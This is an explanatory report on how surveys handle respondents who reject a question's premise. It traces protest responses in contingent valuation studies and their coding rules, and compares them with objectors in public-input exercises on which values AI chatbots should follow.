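# How to treat people who reject the question when asking the public what values AI should follow

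## What does it mean to reject the premise of a question?

Premise rejection means refusing to accept an assumption behind a question. The person objects to the question's options, trade-off, sponsor or purpose instead of choosing an answer. Economists have seen such refusals for decades in surveys that ask what people would pay for clean water or wildlife, and they call them protest responses. Civic groups and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem when they ask the public which values AI systems should follow.

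In the spring of 1989, researchers wrote to 1,500 households in New England about bald eagles, coyotes and wild turkeys. They asked some households whether they would give a stated sum each year to a fund without which the eagle would vanish from the region. People who answered no then picked a reason from a list. One reason, "I refuse to place a dollar value on it", was meant for people who cared about saving the eagle but would not price it. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, report that 36% of the people who refused on such ethical grounds had donated money to wildlife management in the previous year, compared with 38% of people who did not protest. The group was small, about 36 people across all three animals, but at least some of its members clearly valued wildlife.

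When a developer asks people which rule a chatbot should follow, someone might reply that no company should set such rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for example, had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank sets of four chatbot answers, and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by stating that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. An objector could quote that line back at the company, perhaps in the box for explanations, but could not express the objection by ranking four answers.

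### Asking people for a price

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay, or whether they would pay a stated sum, for something that has no market price. A person's willingness to pay is the most money they would give up to obtain the good. The answer is "contingent" on an imaginary market, which the researchers have to describe in some detail. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005) gives the usual order of a questionnaire. It begins with the sponsor and the topic, followed by questions about what people already know and think about the good. The scenario comes next: what the project would do, who would carry it out, how people would pay, and what happens if nobody acts. The money question follows, and the questionnaire ends with debriefing questions, such as the list of reasons in the eagle survey, and questions about characteristics such as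 age and income.

The payment vehicle is the way the survey says the money would be collected, such as a tax, a fee, a higher price or a donation. It matters because, as Carson and Hanemann stress, people typically put a value on the whole programme for providing a good, including the payment. Someone who loves eagles may therefore still dislike a programme to protect them.

Researchers can ask the money question in several formats. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates most of them with a proposal to improve the landscape around Stonehenge, funded by a yearly tax increase. In the open-ended format, the interviewer asks for the most the person would pay. In the payment card format, the person picks from a row of amounts, such as £0 to more than £200. In the yes/no format, the person accepts or declines a single sum, such as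 £5, which researchers vary at random across the sample. Some researchers then ask about a second sum, such as £10 after a yes or £1 after a no. In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several features, including cost, and researchers infer from many such choices what each feature is worth.

Respondents to a yes/no survey don't state the most they would pay, so analysts estimate the average from how support falls as the price rises. Carson and Hanemann use a study of oil spills off California's Central Coast, in which 68.9% of people offered a price of $5 would pay it and 28.9% of those offered $220 would. If the analyst values each share of the population at the highest offered price it would accept, the result is a lower bound on average willingness to pay, in this case $85.39. Multiplying this by the population gives a total that officials can compare with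 the cost of prevention. A protester in such a survey answers "no", and Halstead and colleagues warn that the analyst may mistake this for a low willingness to pay.

Governments wanted these totals because most of what they provide has no price. In the 1950s, the US National Park Service commissioned surveys on what visitors wanted and would pay. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, appointed a panel, which concluded in 1993 that careful studies could yield estimates reliable enough for legal proceedings over environmental damage. The rules under Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, also allow contingent valuation to be used to estimate the value people place on a thing merely because it exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*. But the economist Jerry Hausman still held in 2012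 that having no number was better than having one from contingent valuation.

### Answers that look like a rejection

A protest response is an answer from someone who rejects the premise of a valuation survey. It is often recorded as a zero or a "no" that does not show what the good is worth to the person, and several quite different answers look the same in the data. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 studies and found no consensus on how to tell protests from sincere zeros.

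A true zero comes from someone who accepts the question but would pay nothing for the good, because it is worth nothing to them or, under most coding rules, because they cannot afford to pay. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* (2014), 131 of the 353 people who would not contribute to a bird fund said they could not afford it, and the researchers counted them as true zeros. The OECD describes a study of new electricity pylons that also counted indifference as a zero. People who might prefer the old design could say what they would do to keep it, and the researchers recorded the answer that they would do nothing, "as I don't really care", as a willingness to pay of zero.

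A tie is also different from rejecting the premise, since the person may like both options very much. Someone who compares two translations of a letter and finds them equally good has accepted the comparison and completed it. Public votes on pairs of chatbot answers often let people choose a tie or say that both answers are bad. Of the votes used in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Data sets do not always distinguish the two clearly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, and the label there for rejecting both answers is "tie (bothbad)". An analyst who merges every label that begins with "tie" would count these rejections as ordinary ties.

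Some people have no answer, or give one they don't mean, without rejecting the question. In *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, Frey and Pirscher (2019) asked 1,335 people in Germany how much more they would pay for eggs, pork and chicken if the animals had better lives, and offered a list of reasons for the amount. One reason was that "animal welfare is a moral question and cannot be regulated with money" (8.1% of answers), which is a clear case of premise rejection. Another was that the question was too difficult or the person needed more information (3.9%). That is a "don't know", although Frey and Pirscher coded it as a protest. A third was that the person had guessed or made up the number (3.8%), which is careless answering. Misunderstanding is harder to detect. Respondents had to enter amounts in eurocents, so someone who typed "2" and meant two euros would have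 offered a hundredth of what they intended.

Frey and Pirscher conclude from these low shares that protest is neither irrational nor a failure to understand, and the moral reasons people gave support this conclusion. But Frey and Pirscher measured irrationality and confusion largely by whether people ticked a box admitting to a guess or to difficulty, and confused people may not know they are confused.

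Careless entries turn up in AI data too. For *CoVal*, a data set from OpenAI's public-input work, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants write down what a good chatbot answer should do. They removed entries such as "+1" and "I like this", as well as entries largely irrelevant to the prompt. This is reasonable, but an objection to the whole exercise could easily look irrelevant to a prompt about universal basic income.

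People who answer strategically accept the question but give the answer that benefits them. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in pretending to want a public good less than they do. A household that wants a clean river may say £0 if it expects its bill to depend on the amount it states. Carson and Hanemann think that much apparent protest is strategic, since a person who calls a tax unfair may mainly want to avoid paying it. They have a point, but the answer alone will rarely show whether someone is protesting or free riding, because a sincere objector and a free rider can tick the same box.

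Finally, some people never take part and give no reason. Only 37.5% of those who received the New England survey responded, and Halstead and colleagues do not know how many of the rest were protesting.

### Four ways of asking about AI

A dilemma survey presents a short story in which values conflict and a fixed list of things an AI system could do. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A question is a forced choice when people can pick only from the list. An outside option is a listed answer, such as "none of these", that lets people decline every alternative.

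Developers use pairwise comparisons to train chatbots through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these picks, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, object that a pick does not show the person's reason, how strongly they feel, or whether they are expressing a private taste or a view of the public good. They add that people cannot use a pick to express a wish that neither answer raised.

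Online statement voting is less restrictive. Organisers post short statements, and participants vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can usually add their own statements too. Software then groups people who vote alike and searches for statements with support across the groups. The AI developer Anthropic used this approach in Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draft a chatbot's principles with the American public. Someone who rejects the question can submit the objection as a statement, if the moderators allow it. But a "pass" may come from someone who is unsure, bored or opposed to the whole exercise.

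In a deliberating assembly, organisers choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts and argue with each other, and ask them for joint recommendations. The remit is the question they must answer and the limits on the answer. A participant who objects to the question has time and an audience, but a narrow remit can still keep the objection out of the recommendations. The term "alignment assembly" can refer to any process, online or in person, that gathers public views to guide how AI is built or governed.

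### What an AI participant may turn down

The categories below are original to this report and sort refusals by what the person is rejecting. Their wording is illustrative, and the valuation examples are the closest parallels but don't match exactly.

| What the person rejects | In a question about AI | In a valuation survey |
|---|---|---|
| The options | Both of these answers are bad | Neither of these plans is any good |
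| The trade-off | Honesty is not for weighing against kindness | I will not put a price on an eagle |
| The use of AI for the task | A human being should decide this | Pay for it with taxes, not donations |
| The organiser's right to ask | No company should set these rules | You have no business asking me this |
| The building of the system | Nobody should make this at all | The government should not start new programmes |

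The way a person words an answer can hint at what they are rejecting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 1,500 written replies from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Many attached conditions to their wishes, but some wrote absolute rules, such as that a model should never refuse to discuss a topic. Someone who holds such a rule firmly will have trouble with any survey that asks how much of it they would give up.

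*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) let participants opt out of AI help with dilemmas. When the AI would only be consulted, between 5% and 17% opted out, depending on how strongly they favoured one of the competing values over the other. When the AI would act for them, between 33% and 45% did. People with a stronger preference between the values opted out more often for consulting and drafting, but there was no statistically significant link for acting. That would fit a general reluctance to let a machine act, whatever one's values, but with only 121 participants, the study could have missed a link. Some participants may also have opted out because they disliked the particular advisers on offer, which would be a rejection of the options rather than of AI help.

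A British study cited by the OECD offers a precedent for distrust of the organiser. It met considerable resistance to water bills as the method of payment just after the government had privatised the water utilities. People's feelings about clean water had presumably not changed much, but their money would now go to private companies.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Offering better answers may satisfy someone who thought both were bad, but not someone who denies the company's right to choose. A single "none of these" button lets both people object but doesn't record which objection they have.

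### Where the comparison with prices fails

An economist who cannot tell what a protester would pay can enter zero and, as Halstead and colleagues suggest, treat the result as a lower bound. This works because paying nothing means the same thing in every survey. Rules of conduct have no equivalent of zero, because a chatbot whose developer writes no rule about suicide or elections will still respond somehow when a user brings them up.

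Prices also add up. A protected coastline serves everyone at once, so its benefit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Views about how a chatbot should behave have no common unit, and anyone who wants a total must invent a formula. Hitzig and colleagues did so openly. Their participants rated possible features of an answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Each feature that an answer has contributes

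average rating × (number of raters)^¼

to the answer's score, which they then divide by the highest score achievable. A feature with an average rating of 6 from 16 people contributes 12, and the same average from 81 people contributes 18. Had they simply added up the ratings, the second feature would have counted about five times as much as the first instead of one and a half times. They say themselves that theirs is not the only method or necessarily the best one. The scale does have a zero in the middle, but it stands for a participant who does not care about the feature either way, and the person who objects to the company's setting rules at all cares a good deal.

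## How many people reject valuation questions, and why?

In the average environmental valuation survey, about 18% of respondents protest, and the highest recorded share is 59%. These figures come from *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010), which collected 254 samples from 157 studies. Most of the studies did not explain well how they identified protests, so the average mixes different definitions.

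How many people protest depends heavily on what the survey is about. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2013), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, pooled individual answers from 38 contingent valuation and choice experiment surveys. Only 2 of 6,422 people protested when asked about locally produced apples and honey, but 773 of 1,387 (56%) did when asked about protecting the Wadden Sea, on the North Sea coast, from rising sea levels. Familiarity may explain some of this difference, since most people have bought apples but few have had to decide what a coastline is worth to them.

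Protesters make up a much larger share of the people who refuse to pay. Rankin and Robinson cite several studies in which protesters accounted for 50% to 73% of all zeros. The range is wider among the 38 pooled surveys. In a survey on tap water in Poland, researchers classed 132 of the 134 people who would not pay as protesters. In a survey on water quality in Scotland, 208 of 221 people would not pay, but researchers classed only 2 as protesters. Poles and Scots are unlikely to differ that much in their attitude to surveys, so the researchers' rules for recognising a protest probably explain part of the gap.

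People with a personal stake in the good being valued tend to protest less. Puri, Levers and Pradhananga (2026), in *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, report two 2021 surveys about zebra mussels, carp and other invasive species in Minnesota lakes. They asked people whether they would vote for a yearly increase of $20 to $100 in their property tax or rent, with the money reserved for controlling these species. Of 213 general residents, 16.4% protested, compared with 4.3% of 844 lakeshore property owners on a lake advocacy group's mailing list.

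Much of this difference comes from how many people voted no. Among those who gave a firm no, protesters made up 67% of the general residents and 55% of the lake group. Few people answered either survey (19% of the residents and 8% of the lake group), and some of those who threw it away may have been protesting too. A personal stake doesn't always make people more willing to pay. Puri and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 23% of Minnesota boaters protested. These boaters already paid for the control of invasive species through their boat registration.

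### What raises or lowers the rate

Average rates cannot separate the effect of a survey from the effect of the people who happened to answer it. Meyerhoff and colleagues could do so because they had data on each of 52,935 respondents, 11% of whom were protesters. They used a hierarchical logistic model. It is logistic because the outcome has two values, protest or no protest, and hierarchical because people are grouped within surveys, and everyone in a group has read the same scenario. In simplified form:

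log(odds of protest) = overall level + effects of the survey's features + the survey's unexplained deviation + effects of the person's traits

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of people protest, the odds of protest are 1 to 9. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when one feature changes and the others stay the same. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which is a protest rate of about 18%, while doubling the rate itself would give 20%. This difference grows as protest becomes more common.

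The table gives the main statistically significant results. Its last column applies each odds ratio to a survey in which 10% of people would otherwise protest.

| Feature | Person or survey | Odds ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good has no market price | Survey | 5.33 | 37% |
| Open-ended question instead of a choice experiment | Survey | 1.68 | 16% |
| Internet survey instead of post or interview | Survey | 0.45 | 5% |
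| The "no change" option is the person's current situation | Survey | 0.75 | 8% |
| The person uses the good | Person | 0.76 | 8% |
| Children live at home | Person | 1.15 | 11% |
| The person is 30 years older | Person | about 1.35 | 13% |

The figure for goods without a market price is the largest and needs the most careful interpretation. All the surveys on market goods were choice experiments, so the figure compares choice experiments about things like chicken with choice experiments about things like forests. It falls to 3.5 when Meyerhoff and colleagues leave out the two surveys with the most protest and the two with the least. When they look only at the 14,178 people who refused to pay, this effect and the effect of using the good disappear, while the effects of internet surveys and of children at home remain. Whether a good has a market price and whether people use it therefore seem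 to influence whether they refuse to pay, and to have little to do with whether a refuser protests, which matches the pattern in Minnesota.

The evidence on whether question format affects protest rates is mixed. In a survey about routing motorways through open countryside, 30% of people protested when they had to name their own sum, 17% when they faced a yes/no question and 8% in a choice experiment. But in two German surveys on forest biodiversity, the rates for a payment card and a choice experiment were nearly the same, between 45% and 48%. Meyerhoff and colleagues write in their discussion that yes/no questions also raise protest compared with choice experiments, but their estimate for the full sample is in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

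A low protest rate in a choice experiment may not mean that fewer people object. Researchers look for protesters only among people who choose "no change" every time, so they miss anyone who dislikes the exercise but picks another option once, out of curiosity or boredom. Meyerhoff and colleagues similarly note that more rounds of choice give people more chances to pick something other than "no change".

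The internet result is similarly ambiguous. Members of online panels have volunteered to answer questionnaires and have practice doing so, which may make them more willing to accept an imaginary market. Meyerhoff and colleagues leave open whether this biases the results. If few people object when developers consult online volunteers about AI, the reason may likewise be that those who would object did not sign up.

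People given longer descriptions of the scenario were less likely to protest. The odds ratio is 0.999 for each extra word, which Meyerhoff and colleagues call a small impact, but it compounds to about 0.6 over 500 extra words. That figure is rough because the published ratio is rounded. The number of questions before the valuation made no significant difference, and neither did gender, income or the use of a tax as the payment vehicle.

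Two of these null results show how unstable such findings can be. *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010), an earlier version with 10 surveys and 22,049 people, found that richer people protested less and that taxes reduced protest. Neither effect was significant in the later version, which had 38 surveys.

Meyerhoff and colleagues attribute about 58% of the variation in protest to the surveys and 42% to the people. Of that 58%, 51 percentage points come from differences between surveys that the measured features don't explain. The wording of the scenario, the reputation of the sponsor, local politics and the rules for coding protests could all contribute to these differences. The surveys are not a random sample. They came mainly from the three researchers and from colleagues willing to share data, and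 more than 70% of the respondents answered online.

### Taxes, distrust and other people's bills

The protesters in Minnesota could tick reasons for their answer, and 19 of the 35 among the general residents said they would not support a rise in property taxes, whatever the amount or purpose. This is an objection to the payment vehicle and doesn't show what they think of zebra mussels. Rankin and Robinson list studies in which objections to tax reflected distrust of government, opposition to new programmes, a belief that the government should pay from existing funds, or a hope of influencing the actual tax rate.

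Changing how the money would be collected doesn't reliably solve the problem. Compared with taxes, Meyerhoff and Liebe found more protest with entrance fees and less with surcharges on a water or energy bill. The later meta-study included no surveys with entrance fees, so it provides no check on that part of the result. People may object to almost any way of collecting money if it seems unfair where they live, as the British did with water bills after privatisation.

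Distrust was the most common reason among the protesters in the lake group. Twelve of 36 distrusted the government or the programme, compared with 6 of the 35 general residents. The numbers are small, but it would make sense if people who follow an issue closely had stronger opinions about the officials in charge of it. Rankin and Robinson describe research in which people answered zero to tell the authorities they had no faith in how the authorities spend money. Such a person might pay quite a lot to a body they trusted.

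Other protesters think that someone else should pay. In a British study on adding fluoride to tap water, some said that the water companies should. Where someone is clearly to blame for the damage, this is an ordinary moral judgement, and people seem to make such judgements even when they do agree to pay. Spash (2000), in *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation*, describes research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in which people would pay more to prevent damage caused by humans than the same damage from natural causes. An economist who thinks of the payment as a purchase would expect people to pay the same for both, because they get the same thing.

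### Not knowing enough to answer

Some people refuse because they lack information. Mørkbak and colleagues found that people who knew more about the good were about 4 percentage points less likely to protest. Together with the result on longer scenarios, this suggests that fewer people would protest if they understood the proposal better. But people who know more about a good may also care more about it, and protest less for that reason.

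Interviews give a fuller picture of people's reasons than tick boxes. For *I struggled with this money business*, Clark, Burgess and Harrison (2000) interviewed people who had answered a valuation survey about a UK nature conservation policy. The respondents doubted their own figures. They had struggled to understand the scheme and what it might be worth, and they could not value it without knowing about other schemes elsewhere in the country. They also felt that money was the wrong measure for nature. They accepted that conservation involves hard economic choices, but disputed that such a survey was a democratic way to make them. They wanted an institution where local people could discuss the decision with scientists and policy-makers.

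A person can reject the premise and still give a number. Some may do so out of politeness. According to an earlier study by Burgess and colleagues, people named a sum because the interview pressured them or because they trusted the experts who were asking. If this is common, protest rates understate how many people reject the question.

Brouwer, Powe and colleagues (1999) object in *Public Attitudes to Contingent Valuation and Public Consultation* that the survey behind that earlier study was experimental and fell short of established good practice. They ran their own test in the Norfolk and Suffolk Broads, a wetland in the east of England. They interviewed 2,114 visitors about a scheme to prevent flooding, then invited some of them to group discussions, which 52 attended. The participants supported using both the survey and group discussion to inform the decision, and Brouwer and colleagues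 recommend combining the two.

This is some evidence that a well-made survey provokes less resistance. But the 52 were local people who had given the interviewer their phone number and accepted £25 to attend, which would tend to exclude anyone who thought the survey was nonsense. Participants may also have been reluctant to tell the environmental economists running the discussions that their method was worthless. We can't tell from either set of conversations how common these doubts are in the population.

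### Things that people will not trade

People who refuse to put a price on an eagle deny that it can be exchanged for money at all, which is a more basic objection than one to a tax or an agency. Economists call one version of this attitude a lexicographic preference, because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first is the same. Someone with such a preference for eagles always chooses the option with more eagles and considers money only when the number of eagles is equal, so no finite sum would compensate them for losing one.

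If we take such a person literally, though, they should offer a great deal to save the eagle, perhaps everything beyond what they need to live on. Offering zero makes sense only if they also believe something else, such as that the eagle has a right to exist and nobody should have to buy what is already owed. Similarly, if people think they are entitled to a clean coast, asking what they would pay to keep it denies that entitlement. Researchers can instead ask how much compensation people would accept for the loss, but Rankin and Robinson point out that protests then appear as absurdly high demands.

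Spash argues that economists misread these refusals because of their theory of the consumer. They present the theory as neutral between ethical systems, but it assumes that people judge actions by their consequences and will accept less of one good thing for enough of another. Under those assumptions, a person who values a forest, can afford to pay and still answers zero looks irrational. Spash thinks the person may be consistent but have an ethic that the theory leaves out. Spash quotes the philosopher Alan Holland, who wrote that a request to trade one's principles, even hypothetically, is likely to seem "inappropriate and even morally ...".

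But people who believe in rights do not always protest. In a survey about endangered species, Spash (2000), in *Multiple Value Expression in Contingent Valuation*, found that some people who believed the species had rights protested against payment, while others offered money. Those who offered money had a significant effect on the results. An analyst who removed every protester would therefore still have many believers in rights in the data, and the sums they offered might not be prices in the economist's sense. Spash's later study of recreating fenland in East Anglia, described on the web page *Biodiversity & Ecosystems*, found more evidence that refusal to trade was common.

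Psychologists have a broader term for such commitments. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They propose that such values come from absolute rules about actions, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its result. The theory in *Protected Values* predicts several properties:

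- Quantity matters little. A person who thinks it wrong to destroy a species for profit may object almost as strongly to the loss of one as to the loss of ten.
- It matters who acts. A person may refuse to take part in a destructive deal even if someone else will go through with it anyway.
- The person feels an obligation, which is different from a strong liking.

Valuation surveys provide some evidence for the first property, but this evidence has several explanations. Spash cites a study in which people's willingness to pay to save birds from oil pollution did not differ significantly between 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds. People could have been following an absolute rule against letting birds die in oil, or they could have been giving to a good cause and enjoying the feeling of having helped. In another study Spash cites, 17% of respondents linked their payment for a public good with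 other charitable donations.

Some people who make absolute statements soften them when challenged with a hard case. Researchers then have to decide whether they have corrected an exaggeration or talked someone out of a sincere conviction.

### Which motives carry over to AI?

Dislike of the payment vehicle has no close counterpart in public input on AI, because participants pay nothing. The other motives readily apply. Someone may distrust the company or know too little about how a chatbot works. The earlier objection that no company should set the rules matches the belief about responsibility, and the objection that honesty is not for trading matches the belief about protected values. Baron and Spranca's point about taking part also applies. A person might refuse to help a company choose its rules because they don't want to be involved, even if their help would improve the rules.

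Distrust is widespread enough to matter. According to the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust was the most common reason for protesting even in the Minnesota lake group, where 80% voted for the programme.

Opposition to building the technology is also common. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns against a race to build such systems, and the figure combines people who would never accept the technology with people who set a condition.

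A Minnesota resident who thought controlling carp in a lake was a waste of money could vote against the programme, and a no vote was an ordinary survey answer. Someone who wants nobody to build a more powerful AI has no equivalent option when asked how the system should behave.

Neither poll measures the protest rate for AI, because many people who agree with a pollster that companies are untrustworthy will still answer a company's question. Similarly, valuation researchers have found that some people who agree to pay for a good hold the same beliefs that lead others to protest.

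## How do researchers decide which answers are protests?

Most protest rates are produced in the same way. When a person offers nothing or votes no, researchers ask why, and the person picks a reason from a list. The researchers then use a rule to classify that reason as a protest or a true zero, without consulting the respondent. Mørkbak and colleagues describe this as the usual way of separating the two.

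Rankin and Robinson reproduce the list of reasons from an Australian survey about protecting plants and animals, or Leadbeater's possum in particular. The survey's researchers counted an answer as a protest if the person would not put a dollar value on wildlife, wanted the government to use taxes already paid, had too little information, or objected to the way the survey put the question. They did not count it as a protest if the person could not afford to pay, placed no value on the wildlife, thought society had more important problems, or found the amount too high and wrote in a smaller one. People who wrote in a smaller amount were willing to pay something, but without a blank to fill in, the survey would have recorded a plain "no".

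Before they have such a list, researchers must choose whom to ask, which reasons to offer, and whether people may write their own. They also need a rule for people who give no usable reason, and studies differ sharply on this. Some count an unexplained zero as a protest. One study counted every reason as a protest unless the person could not pay or did not value the good, and a study of energy in Kenya counted everyone who was unwilling to pay as a protester. Of the ten surveys that Mørkbak and colleagues pooled, some counted people as protesters if they chose "no change" and answered "don't know" when asked why, and others did not.

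### The same reason, counted both ways

Researchers also disagree about what a given reason means. The table lists five reasons that some studies coded as protests and others did not. Apart from the entry for Frey and Pirscher, the examples come from the 38 studies in Rankin and Robinson's review.

| Reason | Counted as a protest | Not counted as a protest |
|---|---|---|
| I can't afford it | Survey on a biosphere reserve | Most studies, including one on fluoride in British tap water |
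| I doubt or distrust the programme | Survey on preventing fires in old forests | Survey on adding folic acid to flour |
| I can't name a sum | Survey on illness caused by pollution | Survey on medical treatment during pregnancy |
| I need more information | Australian possum survey | Survey on adding folic acid to flour |
| I already pay enough | Fluoride survey (taxes and water rates) | Frey and Pirscher (food) |

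Some of these disagreements come from different ideas of what the survey is measuring. A person who thinks a fire-prevention programme will fail has a good reason to pay nothing for it. That zero is a sincere answer if the researchers want to know what the proposal is worth to people. But it doesn't measure what an unburnt forest is worth to that person, who was valuing a programme they expected to fail.

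Answers from people who have difficulty naming a sum are harder to interpret. In the pollution survey, people said they would like to avoid the illness but could not say what that was worth to them, and the researchers counted this as a protest. In the pregnancy survey, someone wrote that they couldn't "really put a price on something that involves your unborn child", and the researchers counted it as a true zero. They thought people might not have grasped the spirit of the questionnaire, but even if that's so, it is a strange reason to conclude that the treatment was worth nothing to them.

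Other codings are hard to defend on any view. The forest survey counted "Fire is natural and benefits forest" as a protest. Someone who believes this has accepted the question and thinks the programme would do harm, so their value for it is zero or less. The biosphere survey did the same with people who said they didn't like the proposed actions. Both rules treated people who opposed a project as if they had rejected the survey.

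Rankin and Robinson find some agreement. Researchers generally count an answer as a protest if the person objects to taxation, distrusts government or believes that government should pay. They generally count it as a true zero if the person cannot pay or has no interest in the good, and they keep true zeros in the data. Rankin and Robinson also recommend offering a "don't know" option and asking people who choose it or answer zero for their reasons. But many studies state their rule vaguely or not at all, and some use "zero valuation" and "protest bid" interchangeably. Readers of these studies cannot work out how a different rule would have changed the results.

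### One survey, two protest rates

Frey and Pirscher show how much the definition of a protest matters with a survey on farm animals, which they ran in Germany between December 2015 and February 2016. They recruited most people through a university mailing list of about 18,000 addresses, and 1,660 completed the survey. They then dropped 325 vegetarians and vegans for not consuming the products, which left 1,335. This choice is surprising in a study of protest, because many vegetarians eat eggs, the subject of the first question, and people who refuse meat on principle seem especially likely to object to a question about the price of pork.

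Each person answered four open-ended questions. One asked how much more they would pay for six eggs (then €1.32) if farmers raised the male chicks instead of killing them. Another asked how much more they would pay for a kilo of pork (then €4.95) if each pig had an extra square metre. The other two concerned pain relief for piglets during castration and more space for chickens. One version of the questionnaire showed everyone the list of reasons, while the other showed it only to people who offered either nothing or more than 40% of the usual price. The paper is inconsistent about which version was which, but the sums people offered did not differ significantly between them.

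The table gives the reasons in shortened form. The "zero protesters" are people who offered zero and gave a protest reason.

| Reason | Share of all answers | Share among zero protesters | Protest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare is really important and I want to show this by paying | 57.3% | 25.6% | No |
| Other (free text) | 17.4% | 21.2% | Depends on the text |
| It is a moral question that money cannot regulate | 8.1% | 20.8% | Yes |
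| Individuals can't solve this, so the government should | 5.2% | 13.5% | Yes |
| Too difficult, or I need more information | 3.9% | 10.1% | Yes |
| I guessed, or had no special reason | 3.8% | 4.1% | No |
| Animal welfare is no goal for me | 1.7% | 0.3% | No |
| I already pay enough for food | 1.1% | 1.2% | No |
| I can expect animal welfare and should not pay for it | 1.0% | 2.7% | Yes |
| I already spend a lot on animal welfare initiatives | 0.3% | 0% | No |
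| It is unfair to ask me to pay | 0.2% | 0.5% | Yes |

Under the narrow definition, protesters are only those who offered zero and gave a protest reason. This group had 116 people, or 8.7% of the sample. The wide definition includes anyone who gave a protest reason, whatever they offered, and raises the share to 32.3%. So about three quarters of the people who gave a protest reason never combined it with an offer of zero.

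A zero on one of the four questions was enough to put someone in the narrow group, so the same person could refuse to pay for more space for pigs and still offer money for the chicks. This probably explains why a quarter of the reasons in that group were that animal welfare is really important and the person wants to show it by paying. Frey and Pirscher also raised both totals by counting "too difficult" as a protest. If they had treated difficulty as the pregnancy survey did, a tenth of the reasons in the narrow group would not have counted as protests.

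Frey and Pirscher conclude that almost no zeros were sincere, and they give three figures for this. All three count people who said that animal welfare was no goal for them, but each is a share of something different:

- 0.4% is the share of the reasons given by the zero protesters.
- 1.8% is the share of all answers in the survey, although one passage attaches it to the zero protesters.
- 5.2% is a share of people, namely 6 of the 116 zero protesters.

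None of these figures is the share of zeros that were sincere. The group of 116 included only people who had given a protest reason, so it was bound to contain few sincere zeros. Someone who offered nothing four times, and said each time that animal welfare was not a goal, would not be in it. Finding the share of sincere zeros would require counting how many of all the zeros came with that reason, which the paper does not report.

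### People who pay and still object

The standard routine assumes that anyone who agrees to pay has accepted the question. Jorgensen and Syme (2000), in *Protest responses and willingness to pay*, tested this with surveys on stormwater pollution in four Australian state capitals. They measured protest beliefs both in people who would pay and in people who wouldn't. The cities' surveys differed in the proposed works, the prices, the method of payment and the institution in charge. In all four, people's beliefs about the government's role and their right to clean waterways reflected a general attitude towards paying. This attitude was a better predictor than price of whether people would pay.

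Meyerhoff and Liebe put a set of protest statements to everyone in a German survey on forest biodiversity in *Protest beliefs in contingent valuation* (2006). The strength of people's protest beliefs was related to whether they would pay at all and to how much the payers offered. In *Do protest responses to a contingent valuation question and a choice experiment differ?* (2008), they found that stronger protest beliefs went with lower willingness to pay in both the contingent valuation and the choice experiment, although in one of the two regions the link was weaker in the choice experiment.

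These results fit Spash's finding that, among people who believed endangered species have rights, some refused to pay and others offered money. A survey that asks only refusers for their reasons will miss the objections of those who pay.

An attitude scale avoids this problem. Researchers write several statements, such as "It is not fair to ask me to pay", and everyone rates each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then find the statements that people tend to answer alike and combine them into a score. Cunha-e-Sá, Madureira and colleagues (2010), in *Protesting or Justifying?*, did the first part of this with 706 visitors to the Douro, a wine region in northern Portugal. Interviewers asked whether visitors would pay between €10 and €100 a year, on top of their income tax, so that winegrowers would keep the traditional landscape, and then read out 15 statements.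 Visitors tended to answer five of these alike, all about distrust of public institutions and unfair payment.

Visitors very often agreed with these five statements. About 89% agreed that current taxes should pay for the landscape, 82% that they already paid enough tax for it, and 68% that it was unfair to ask them. Yet 32% said they would pay. Since 89% and 32% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of the visitors must have wanted current taxes to cover the cost and still said they would pay more.

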